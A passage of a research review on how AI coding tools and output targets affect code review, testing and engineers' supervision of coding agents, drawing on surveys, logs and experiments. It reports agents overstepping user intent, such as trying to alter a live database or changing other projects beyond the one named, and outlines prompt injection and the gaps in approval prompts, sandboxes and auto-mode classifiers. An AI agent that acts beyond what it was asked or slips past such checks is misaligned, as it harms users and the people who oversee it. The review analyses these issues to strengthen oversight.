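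In the first month, the projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months, possibly because some developers gave up on the tool. But the number of warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and stayed up. The code's complexity, a measure of how hard it is to understand, rose by 42% and also stayed up.

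Most of this came from growth in the amount of code. When the researchers adjusted for that growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. Problems can therefore build up in projects with no productivity mandate simply because people produce more code. The study did not measure whether reviewers became less careful, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

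### Security faults and later repairs

Two studies disagree about whether agents or people write more secure code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for eight kinds of suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, ran security scanners on changes to 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Per line of code, agents' changes had 1.14 times as many security findings as people's, and 1.51 times as many serious ones.

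The methods differ enough to explain at least part of the disagreement. Kraishan searched for a short list of patterns and counted pull requests containing any of them. Xia and Miller used a broader scanner, counted findings per line and allowed for differences between projects. Their data are also more recent and come from projects that use agents regularly. Their study is the better guide to whether today's agents introduce more security faults. But neither study confirmed that an attacker could exploit what it found, and some of the code that both attribute to people was probably written with help from AI.

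The results also vary by agent. Kraishan looked for signs that developers had undone a change within 90 days, and found them for 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. These figures are rough because Kraishan counted later changes to the same file whose messages suggested a reversal, and those changes may have undone something else. Most of Codex's pull requests also came from repositories outside the human sample, which can distort a comparison, as Duma and colleagues show. Still, if reviewers approved more of Codex's code because developers rarely had to undo it, their trust may have been reasonable.

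Faults are more likely to go unnoticed in changes that nobody discusses. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that had no comments and found that 98.5% left the number of security vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. This is fairly reassuring, although the figure includes any pull requests that fixed one vulnerability and added another. Projects were as likely to accept pull requests that added vulnerabilities as those that did not.

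Xia and Miller also followed individual lines of code after the merge. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines that agents wrote and 2.7% of the lines that people wrote. People made just over half of the fixes to agents' code, and agents made the rest. Despite the extra scanner findings, fixes labelled as security fixes were not clearly more common for agents' code.

Their study also has the most direct evidence on whether skipping review matters. For each of 177 projects, they calculated the ratio of the rate at which developers replaced or removed agents' lines to the rate for people's lines. This ratio was about 6% higher for every additional ten percentage points of a project's pull requests that were merged without review. That is consistent with review catching problems in agents' code that someone would otherwise have to fix later. However, the link only just reached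 statistical significance, and together the six project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The ratio also counts every rewritten line, not only faulty ones, so the link may arise because projects that skip review use agents for more experimental code that they expect to replace.

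## What engineers say in interviews and surveys

Engineers can explain why they approved a change without comment, for example because they were rushed, tired or satisfied with the code. They can also describe pressure from managers, which, like their reasons, isn't recorded in the repository. But people misremember how they worked two years ago, and an engineer may find it easier to blame her boss than herself for a careless review.

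### Thinner reviews, but no clear rise in missing ones

The most detailed evidence comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, which combines 24 interviews with a survey of 2,590 developers at one large multinational software company. The study does not name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft and the fourth was an intern there. They emailed 28,130 people who had recently commented on a pull request and collected answers from 29 July to 21 August 2026. Of the people emailed, 9% responded and 6% reached the end of the survey.

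Reviewers said how often they ran into various problems, and whether those problems had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI. The researchers showed each person only some of the questions to keep the survey short, and they left out anyone whose career began after the tools arrived. Each comparison therefore uses 242 to 317 answers.

| What reviewers reported | Happens at least half the time | More than before AI | Less than before AI | Adjusted *p*-value |
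|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% | below 0.001 |
| Reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% | below 0.001 |
| Pull request was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% | below 0.001 |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% | 0.03 |
| Pull request lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% | 0.85 |
| Change merged without a review they had wanted to give | 15% | 19% | 14% | 0.73 |

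Reviewers felt more hurried and read less thoroughly than they wanted to, but they did not clearly see more changes merged without their review or without evidence of tests. This pattern would make sense at a company whose merge gates make review mandatory, since reviewers can still skim the code.

The survey is too small to rule out a modest rise in missed reviews. With about 280 answers, the five-point gap between 19% and 14% has a margin of error of roughly seven points. The 28-point gap on thoroughness has a margin of about nine, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

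The question about missed reviews can also leave some out, because a reviewer can only report one if she knew about the change and wanted to look at it. If a team let an AI system approve small changes and told nobody, her answer would not include those changes. One interviewee said he usually noticed such cases only in hindsight.

Reviewers were evenly split on testing, with 34% seeing missing test evidence more often and 34% seeing it less often, so practice may have improved in some teams and worsened in others. Interviewees suggested that AI has led more authors to include tests, but that these tests can be vacuous, meaning they would pass whether or not the code was right. The number of tests could therefore hold steady while their value falls. The even split doesn't support the paper's claim, in its discussion, that AI has made the problem of untested changes less severe.

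With a 9% response rate, the results could be biased, since people who are fed up with code review may be more likely to answer a survey about it. But general discontent alone should have raised complaints of every kind, and some fell. 47% of reviewers said descriptions lacked the context they needed less often than before, while 20% said this happened more often. Reviewers also said that authors ignored their comments less often and respected their time more.

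The result on thoroughness may also reflect higher standards for review since AI arrived, because respondents compared the review they gave with the one they wanted to give. Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code lightly. Now they often can't tell how closely the colleague looked at it, and one interviewee said that every pull request needs the same scrutiny "as if an intern has written the code". A reviewer who used to think 20 minutes was enough for a change and now thinks it needs 40 will fall short of her own standard even if she spends 30.

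### Where the pressure comes from

The interviewees traced the pressure to several sources. Some felt it from leaders. One said, "Leaders just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes," and complained that nobody allows for the time code review takes. Another mentioned having to merge three pull requests a week, and interviewees thought performance reviews may favour numbers like this.

Three pull requests a week is about 13 a month. Developers at the company that set out to double its engineers' output opened far more, 21 a month, before it announced that target. Pull requests vary too much in size for a close comparison, but engineers can evidently feel, even without a 10X target, that management is counting their pull requests.

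Much of the pressure came from colleagues. Authors want their changes merged, and reviewers don't like to hold up a teammate. One interviewee said of authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". This kind of pressure existed long before AI, and it grows with the number of people waiting. The survey didn't cover where the pressure came from, so the 42% of reviewers who felt more pressure to go faster may not be working under a productivity mandate.

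Interviewees said that pressure could lead to shallow or missed reviews, a causal link that company records could not establish. They also gave other reasons. All of them had trouble keeping up with the number of reviews, and in the survey 56% said that keeping up had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. Also, 56% felt more drained by code review than before, while 24% did not. One interviewee recalled being asked to stay in full control of the code but eventually losing the patience to read it line by line.

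The published survey results don't separate these causes, because they show that pressure rose and thoroughness fell but not whether the same people reported both. If engineers who felt no extra pressure read as superficially as those who did, workload or fatigue would be the better explanation.

The interviews may also overstate the problems. The researchers recruited most interviewees from a list of the busiest reviewers in two large code repositories, one of which contains a lot of old code that AI tools handle badly. These reviewers complained that code authors kept repeating mistakes and ignoring feedback, but the survey found that both had become less common. Their remarks about leaders could be similarly unrepresentative, and the survey has no question that would test them.

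### Reading less on purpose

Some engineers choose to read code less closely. In the survey, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Just over half said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. Interviewees who trusted an AI system to catch small mistakes were comfortable leaving those to it.

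Suppose a colleague submits a new way of calculating refunds. A reviewer might once have read all 300 lines and spotted a badly named variable and a rounding error. Now she might ask whether customers who paid with a voucher should get cash back, and leave the line-by-line check to an AI reviewer. She has read less of the code but may have asked the more important question, though if the AI reviewer misses the rounding error, nobody will catch it.

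The survey also asked reviewers how they divide their attention. About 57% select which parts of a pull request to look at, and 36% assess its risk before deciding how closely to read it. To make room for reviewing, 34% set aside more time, so some engineers kept the check and delayed other work. One interviewee said developers kept asking him when they were supposed to do their own work.

To save effort, 38% of reviewers hold back comments on less important issues. A reviewer who does this will approve more changes without comment, even if they still read every line. Part of the apparent decline in careful review in company and repository records may therefore be a decline in comments about small faults. The survey does not measure how large that part is, but reviewers also report reading less thoroughly, which suggests that careful review has declined too.

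### AI reviewers and the workload

Having an AI system do some of the reviewing had no visible effect on overload in this survey. The researchers took four measures of AI use, including whether a person had used AI to review code and how often AI-written comments appeared on the changes they reviewed. None was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not (a correlation of 0.16).

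It is more likely that overloaded people turn to AI than that the tools create work. One interviewee built his own review agent after realising that "I could be spending 8 hours a day on nothing but code reviews". The tools may have helped people like him and still left them busier than colleagues who never needed help, and a single survey could not detect the improvement.

Among users, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their own reviewing and 4% said it had worsened it, while 68% said their reviewing was faster and 11% said it was slower. Yet 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% found at least half the time that the AI's comments missed important issues. These views are compatible, but they are opinions about quality, and only tests with known faults can show what AI reviewers catch.

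### What reviewers think would help

The researchers listed 14 changes to the way teams and organisations handle review and asked people to pick the two most helpful from those they had used or seen. These are some of the results:

| Change | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent behind a change | 36% | 26% |
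| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company measures and prioritises code quality | 24% | 10% |
| The company offers review training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |
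| Meetings or messages about community norms, to improve review culture | 22% | 3% |

The two most popular remedies move work back to the author, who is best placed to do it. Whoever asked an agent for the refund change knows what it was meant to do, so ten minutes of her time may save a reviewer half an hour of guessing.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, workers neglect whatever their employer does not reward, which suggests rewarding review as a remedy. One interviewee thought reviews would go faster if the organisation pushed people to do them, and another complained that "speed is what's being measured". Encouragement without any change in rewards or workload came last.

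The scores favour familiar remedies because people could not choose one they had never encountered. Training is near the bottom of the table, but only 12% had encountered it, and most of those people put it in their top two. The scores also reflect opinions about what helps, and the study has no data on whether any of the changes caught more faults or reduced the workload.

### No time to learn the tools

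Pressure for quick gains can also undermine those gains. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues interviewed 54 developers, matched in 27 pairs, at a large multinational software company. Each pair had the same manager, job level and main programming language, but one member used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. Over about two months in spring 2025, the typical frequent user opened it on 33 days and the typical infrequent user on five or six.

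Many of them described a trap that the researchers call the "productivity pressure paradox". It works in steps:

1. Management buys an AI tool and expects faster work, often with tighter deadlines.
2. Developers need time to learn which tasks the tool handles well and how to instruct it.
3. The deadlines leave no time for that, so developers return to the methods they already know.
4. The gains fail to appear, and the pressure to produce them remains.

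Suppose an engineer needs 20 hours of practice with a tool that will then save her three hours a week. She would recover the practice time in about seven weeks. But if her manager increases her workload on the day she gets the tool, she may never find the 20 hours. One developer called this a "chicken or egg problem". Another expected that "the bar is gonna be raised every year", whether or not the tools made anyone faster.

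Hurried developers in this study cut back on learning. The study has no findings on skipped reviews or tests, and these developers responded to the pressure by using AI less. Developers who go back to writing code by hand may miss their deadlines, but they aren't shipping an agent's work without reading it.

This seems to conflict with the experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, in which developers with a one-hour limit handed larger pieces of work to AI than those with four hours. Skill may explain the difference. An engineer who can already get usable code out of an agent can save time by delegating more, while one who has had bad results will find the old way safer near a deadline. If that is right, the paradox may have been strongest when companies first introduced the tools. The tools have also become much easier to delegate to since spring 2025, so pressure may now push engineers towards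 AI more than away from it.

Demanding heavy AI use without giving engineers time to learn the tools could plausibly affect safety, though Miller and colleagues did not study this link. People learn where a tool tends to fail over months of use, so engineers who get no time to learn will have less idea where to look for mistakes.

The paired design works well for explaining differences between teammates, but it cannot measure the effect of pressure because both members of each pair had the same manager. The researchers say their interviews do not support causal claims. The company promoted AI heavily and its staff may have been guarded, although the interviewer promised confidentiality and did not work on the tools. This study and *Level Up!* were each conducted at a large multinational, largely by Microsoft researchers, so they may describe the same company.

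Developers said that time set aside for learning and teammates' demonstrations on the team's own code helped. One organisation within the company gave its staff three to five learning days per semester. Such measures reduce output somewhat at first, which is hard to justify when every week's output counts towards a target.

### Checking during a hackathon

*Quick Build, Careful Check?* draws on interviews with participants in a 28-hour hackathon in central Europe in September 2025. Teams had to build a working program in that time, which left hardly any time to learn or to check. Skilful use of AI was one of the judging criteria, so they had a reason to use it heavily. No team had rules about checking what the AI produced.

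All the interviewees still wanted to check the AI's output. One said his team never used an answer without editing it, and another said they had to read the code "line by line". They felt responsible for being able to explain what they submitted. This counts against the idea that engineers stop caring about checks as soon as a deadline approaches.

But lack of time and lack of knowledge made it harder to check the AI's work. A computer science student normally gave the AI small tasks so that she could understand each result before using it. At a hackathon, she said, "I had to let it write a bigger chunk of code", and afterwards she worried that she could not explain every part. A software engineer working on an unfamiliar data science problem "couldn't really judge a lot of the time" whether the AI was right, and more time alone might not have solved that.

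The researchers conclude that checking "appears to be among the steps most likely to be cut". This is a tentative inference from four interviews at a single event, and none of the four interviewees described giving up checks altogether. The student described a change in the size of the pieces she checked. Better evidence shows the same change. In the experiment, developers with a one-hour limit accepted larger pieces of AI work, and in the company survey, 60% of the reviewers said that oversized pull requests had become more common. An engineer can still look at everything before she accepts it but check it less well, because 500 lines at once are harder to follow than ten sets of 50.

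### Less caution and more checking over six months

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, whereas most surveys ask people only once. Ninety-five engineers answered both times. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and through companies that agreed to pass on the invitation. The largest group lived in New Zealand.

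Participants rated whether AI made them spend less or more time on six activities, from 1 (much less) through 3 (about the same) to 5 (much more). Writing code had the largest drop in time, with 82% saying in the second survey that they spent less time on it. Among those who rated the activities in both surveys, the average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.16 for code review and from 2.52 to 2.77 for testing, but neither change was statistically significant.

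Vella and Blincoe subtracted each person's average for designing, writing and restructuring code from their average for reviewing, testing and debugging. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 (*p* = 0.006), so engineers' time shifted towards checking relative to creating. The average for the checking activities alone rose only from 2.77 to 2.92, which could be chance (*p* = 0.06), and was still just below "about the same".

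An engineer can spend a larger share of her time checking code but fewer hours on it. For example, someone who used to write code for 20 hours a week and check it for ten might now write for ten and check for nine. Checking would then take up nearly half of her total time instead of a third, even though she would spend an hour less on it each week.

Engineers can spend less time on testing without producing fewer tests, because AI can write them. The survey may also have missed some checking. Vella and Blincoe suggest that engineers who read an AI's suggestion and decide whether to accept it may not think of this as "code review". They propose the name "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting AI output.

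In their written answers, some engineers described checking AI output less than before, and others more. One said that six months earlier he had used the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking". Another said that he now spent more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure. The first engineer may have had good reason to trust the tools more, since they had improved, or he may just have grown used to them. These answers don't show how common either change was, and neither engineer mentioned a productivity target.

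Not all developers grew more comfortable with AI tools in those years. The annual Stack Overflow survey, which Vella and Blincoe cite, found that the share of developers with a favourable view of the tools fell from over 70% to 60% by 2025, and that more developers distrusted the accuracy of the output than trusted it. People who distrust a tool but use it every day have to check its work or accept the risk, and accepting the risk is more tempting when they are short of time. Both surveys date from before most engineers worked with agents that can carry out whole tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much engineers check now.

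### What practitioners blame when they write in public

Engineers also discuss these problems in blog posts and on Reddit, where no employer chose the questions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* uses these posts to build a theory of how coding agents change code review. The researchers collected 38,709 documents, removed those that weren't really about code review, and had a language model label the ideas in a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They then worked out by hand how the ideas fit together. The resulting theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them, such as "higher review load decreases review depth".

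The theory is that agents multiply the amount of code each developer can produce while the number of reviewers stays roughly the same, so reviewers read less deeply to keep up. The extra load also wears down their motivation, which makes them read even less deeply. One practitioner wrote that an engineer who reviews 200 AI-generated pull requests in a sprint is "skimming, not reading". A sprint is a fixed block of work, often two weeks, so an engineer who spent all 80 working hours on review would have 24 minutes for each pull request.

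The decline would reinforce itself in several ways. A reviewer who skims a change does not learn how that part of the program works, so she understands less of the next change to it and has more reason to skim. She also gets less practice at finding faults, and a junior colleague who might have learned from her comments gets none. If this is right, a few months of rushed reviewing could weaken a team's checks long after the rush is over.

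The researchers do not describe management pressure as a cause, and none of their 17 numbered propositions mentions delivery deadlines or output targets. The causes they describe are volume, properties of AI-written code such as its polished look and the lack of anyone who can explain it, and the data and copyright risks of using AI.

This doesn't show that pressure has no effect. The researchers searched for writing about code review, so they may have missed complaints about targets or bosses that didn't mention reviews. Pressure can also act through factors the theory does include, since a mandate can raise the volume of code and managers decide how much time engineers have to review it.

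The theory also implies that managers and teams have some control over the outcome. A policy that requires careful human review for risky changes and automated checks for routine ones should keep review thorough where it matters without slowing everything down. Holding people responsible for their AI-written code should also help. One practitioner argued that review improves when a team bans "the AI did it" as an excuse, because engineers then know they are responsible for the result.

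These relationships are hypotheses, which the researchers do not claim to have tested. The documents show what people argue in public, including companies selling review tools and early enthusiasts, and AI may have written some of the text. Under the theory, reviews should become less thorough wherever each reviewer has more work, with or without a productivity target such as 10X. A survey could test this by asking separately about reviewers' workloads and their targets.

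### The question these studies did not ask

None of these studies included a direct question about whether an output target had made engineers skip a security step. The company survey comes closest, since it had separate questions about pressure and thoroughness, but a reviewer who skims a refund change has not necessarily skipped anything her company requires.

A direct survey question would need to specify the safety check and the period, such as "In the past three months, did you merge a change without a required security scan to meet an output target?" A vague question about "cutting corners" would mix serious lapses with trivial ones. Many engineers would hesitate to admit skipping a check in an employer's survey, even an anonymous one.

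Researchers can ask sensitive questions like this with a list experiment. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. Nobody reveals which statements apply, but the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies. If the averages are 1.80 and 1.95, the estimate is 15%.

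The privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 engineers in each group and typical variation in the answers, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so a useful estimate would need several thousand responses. Researchers would also have to ask engineers without a target how often they skip the same scan for any reason. If they skip it just as often, the target probably doesn't cause the skipping and is only an excuse for it.

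## How much freedom engineers give their agents

Coding agent software can log whether an engineer approved a command, refused it or had turned off approval requests. Unlike surveys, these logs don't depend on what engineers will admit. They show how often engineers give up this check, but rarely why.

The check matters because an agent, unlike a tool that only suggests code, usually runs commands with the engineer's own access. If she can delete the online shop's order history from her laptop, so can the agent, and the pull request her colleague reads may not show the deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents at the company in which an agent went further than the user intended, for example by trying to alter a live database. Attackers can also hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection.

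Besides permission prompts, companies can use isolation and limited credentials to restrict agents. Isolation, often a sandbox, makes the operating system block the agent from files and networks outside a set area. Limited credentials give the agent its own login, which might let it read orders but not delete them. Someone has to pay attention to every prompt, while isolation and limited credentials require attention mainly during set-up.

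### What a prompt costs

Suppose an engineer answers 100 prompts a day and spends 20 seconds on each. That takes about 33 minutes a day, or 7% of a 40-hour week. The number of prompts is realistic, since Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says developers face "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day.

Waiting for an engineer's answer can take longer than the engineer spends reading the question. If an agent asks a question two minutes after she leaves for a one-hour meeting, it does nothing for the other 58 minutes. If she runs four agents and each asks a question every ten minutes, she has to answer one every two and a half minutes on average, which leaves little time for other work. She also can't leave an agent working overnight. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with the standard prompts, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

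An engineer with a 10X target might have to finish 50 changes a week, which is hard to do with one agent that stops whenever she isn't there to approve its next action. The target gives her a reason to run several agents at once and let them act without asking. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode, in which software approves most actions, ship about 25% more pull requests. The keenest users may have been the first to turn it on, so this figure doesn't measure the setting's effect, but anyone whose employer counts pull requests has an obvious reason to try it.

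People without a productivity target also dislike waiting. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that the requests defeat the point of being faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### What the usage logs show

Anthropic has published the most detailed usage data, all from its own agent, Claude Code. The figures on experience come from its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and the rest come from its August announcement about auto mode. A "turn" is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

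| What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users approve | 61% |
| Users who have ever bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission prompts bypassed | 25% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with fewer than 50 sessions | about 20% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with 750 sessions | over 40% |
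| Turns that users interrupt, after about 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns that users interrupt, with more experience | about 9% |

The 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users check commands carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every dangerous command still approves 99.9% of prompts, almost the same as the 100% approved by a user who reads nothing. Anthropic argues that users must be approving commands by reflex, because they reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its commands. However, a user can reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and there is little to disagree with in a command that lists the files in a folder.

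By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had saved a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules are very broad. For instance, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly everything, because the agent can write a Python program that deletes files. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are shares of all command-line users or only of those with a rule, so the proportion of all users who allow practically any command could be about a quarter or nearly half.

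The increase in auto-approval with experience might reflect growing trust, but people who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users. The analysis covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least five a day. These users may have wanted full auto-approval from the start. Approval prompts were also the default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering how to change the setting.

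### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often than new users do. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If that is right, counting the approval prompts an engineer has switched off would overstate how much supervision they have given up.

The higher interruption rate is some evidence for this, but turning off approval prompts could account for part of it. Without the prompts, users can't stop the agent by refusing a command, so they have to interrupt it.

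Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Anthropic found that the most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found something similar. Of these, 65% said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task, and 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

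Watching an agent works better for keeping it on task than for preventing sudden damage. An engineer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong code can stop it and lose only a few minutes' work. But a command that deletes a database may finish before she can react, and she won't see it at all if she is asleep or watching three other agents.

Less supervision can also be justified. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, although an agent can complete a task and still cause harmful side effects.

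### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Wu and colleagues asked developers about their review of both an agent's code and its commands. They listed seven types of action and asked how often developers approved each one without close review. For at least one type, 64% often did. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

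Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. Researchers who look only at pull requests could therefore see a team reviewing code carefully and miss that its agents run commands without close review.

Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more of these approvals for six of the seven types.

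The survey has weaknesses that matter for these comparisons. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mainly because many people finished too quickly to have answered seriously. People who tend to pick high ratings would appear both more aware and more careless. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible, so the 64% is not a count of mistakes.

People seem to pay more attention to riskier requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (they could choose more than one answer). But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time.

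### How a shortcut becomes normal

Diane Vaughan, an American sociologist, coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for what happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that officials knew of a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, and repeatedly approved flights anyway. Each time a shuttle came back safely, the fault looked more acceptable. Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

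*The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red, uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. With permissions, an engineer might start by approving requests to list files without reading them. Nothing bad happens, so she adds a rule that allows the test program to run, then one that allows any Python program. A month later she turns the prompts off. Each step is a small change from the one before, and a new colleague who copies her settings starts with the prompts already off.

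The trouble is that a clean record proves little when accidents are rare. Suppose one command in 10,000 does serious harm if nobody stops it, and her agents run 100 commands a day. The chance that she gets through a month of 20 working days without harm is

(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.82.

So four in five engineers would finish the month without a harmful command and believe that the prompts had been a waste of time. Over 230 working days, only about one in ten would have no harmful commands. A company with 500 such engineers would have about five a day, so it could learn of the risk within a week, while most of its engineers wouldn't discover it in a month. But the company would have to collect the records, and only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit what their agents do.

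In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short comment on Rehberger's essay, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes a loss big enough to make headlines.

A team that measures how often its agents run harmful commands and finds the rate negligible has a good reason to drop an approval prompt. That isn't deviance in Vaughan's sense, which applies to teams whose only evidence is that nothing has gone wrong yet. Such deviance, like the drift Rasmussen described, can happen without an output target, though a target may speed it up.

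### Fewer prompts, firmer limits

The main reply to Rehberger's worry is that frequent prompts themselves make engineers habituated, so a few prompts and firm isolation of the agent could be safer than constant prompts.

Anthropic tested how well people read prompts by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

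The share of testers who rejected the dangerous command fell from 17% to 5%, as it would if they were becoming habituated. But about five in six approved it even early on, so repetition can't be the main reason they missed it. They may not have understood the command, or may not have cared about a test environment that held nothing of their own. Engineers with real customer data at stake would probably do better, though this experiment can't show by how much.

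Sandboxes make most permission prompts unnecessary. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write files inside the project folder and blocks its network access unless the user allows it. Anthropic says this reduced permission prompts by 84% (InfoQ, 2026). The engineer with 100 prompts a day would then get 16, which would take her about five minutes. She could spend a full minute on each and still save 17 minutes a day.

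Salerno and colleagues found that 82% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Some auto-approval therefore replaces one check with another. The headline figures count any session without permission prompts as auto-approval, whether it runs in a sandbox with made-up customer data or on a laptop with access to the live database, even though the risks are very different.

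Someone has to configure isolation for each new tool, and a task that needs the internet won't work until they allow access to it. In a later account of its security work, Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures occurred in containment, the part of its defences that had received the most engineering effort. An agent can also do things the user didn't want without leaving its sandbox. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well.

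Auto mode is a compromise for work that does not suit a sandbox. The agent can read files and edit the project freely. A second AI model checks riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide on these actions again. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

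An earlier test used 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and auto mode let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every approval prompt. It suits people who would otherwise turn the prompts off or click through them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic ran or paid for all these comparisons, and it benefits commercially when agents run for longer.

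Salerno and colleagues describe some independent evidence from an experiment by Yan, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions in one of three ways: approving each action, leaving the decisions to an AI model, or writing rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them as prompts, and they then approved most of the overreach. Setting limits in advance may therefore help only if people decide at that point what to allow.

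### Convenience or pressure?

None of these data measure employer pressure. Anthropic's published figures don't separate engineers with output targets from those without, or paid work from hobby projects. They show that people turn off prompts, and the time saved is enough to explain why. The testers who approved dangerous commands had no productivity mandate, so prompts can fail without one. Pressure could still make matters worse, but these figures can't show whether it does.

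The closest evidence comes from two practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues. One said that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". He would have the agent generate the code, test that it worked and ship it. The other often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver or finish something. Both themselves linked haste to lighter supervision, but a three-hour deadline can occur in any job, and neither mentioned a company target. In the survey, 31% said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects, which doesn't suggest that having an employer generally makes people careless.

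Wu and colleagues found that developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were slightly more likely to approve code they did not fully understand (a correlation of 0.207). That pressure may come from colleagues or strangers online as much as from a manager, and the result covers approving code but not approving commands.

Employers can also choose permission settings directly, as can the tool's supplier, so an engineer who sees few permission prompts may never have decided to give them up. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have also started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

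Auto-approval in general will therefore become a weaker indicator of what individual engineers choose. Bypassing every check, including the automated one, still takes a deliberate step. A company that introduces an output target for some teams could compare how often engineers take that step before and after, both in those teams and in teams without the target that have the same default settings and do similar work.

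## Whether automated review makes up for less human review

Auto mode lets software approve an agent's commands, and many companies now also have software review the agent's code. At the company that set out to double its engineers' output, automated review became more common than human review. Whether such a company has dropped a check or only automated it depends partly on how thorough its human reviewers were. A colleague who read every line and asked why the change was needed is harder to replace than one who clicked "approve" without reading.

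### How an AI reviewer works

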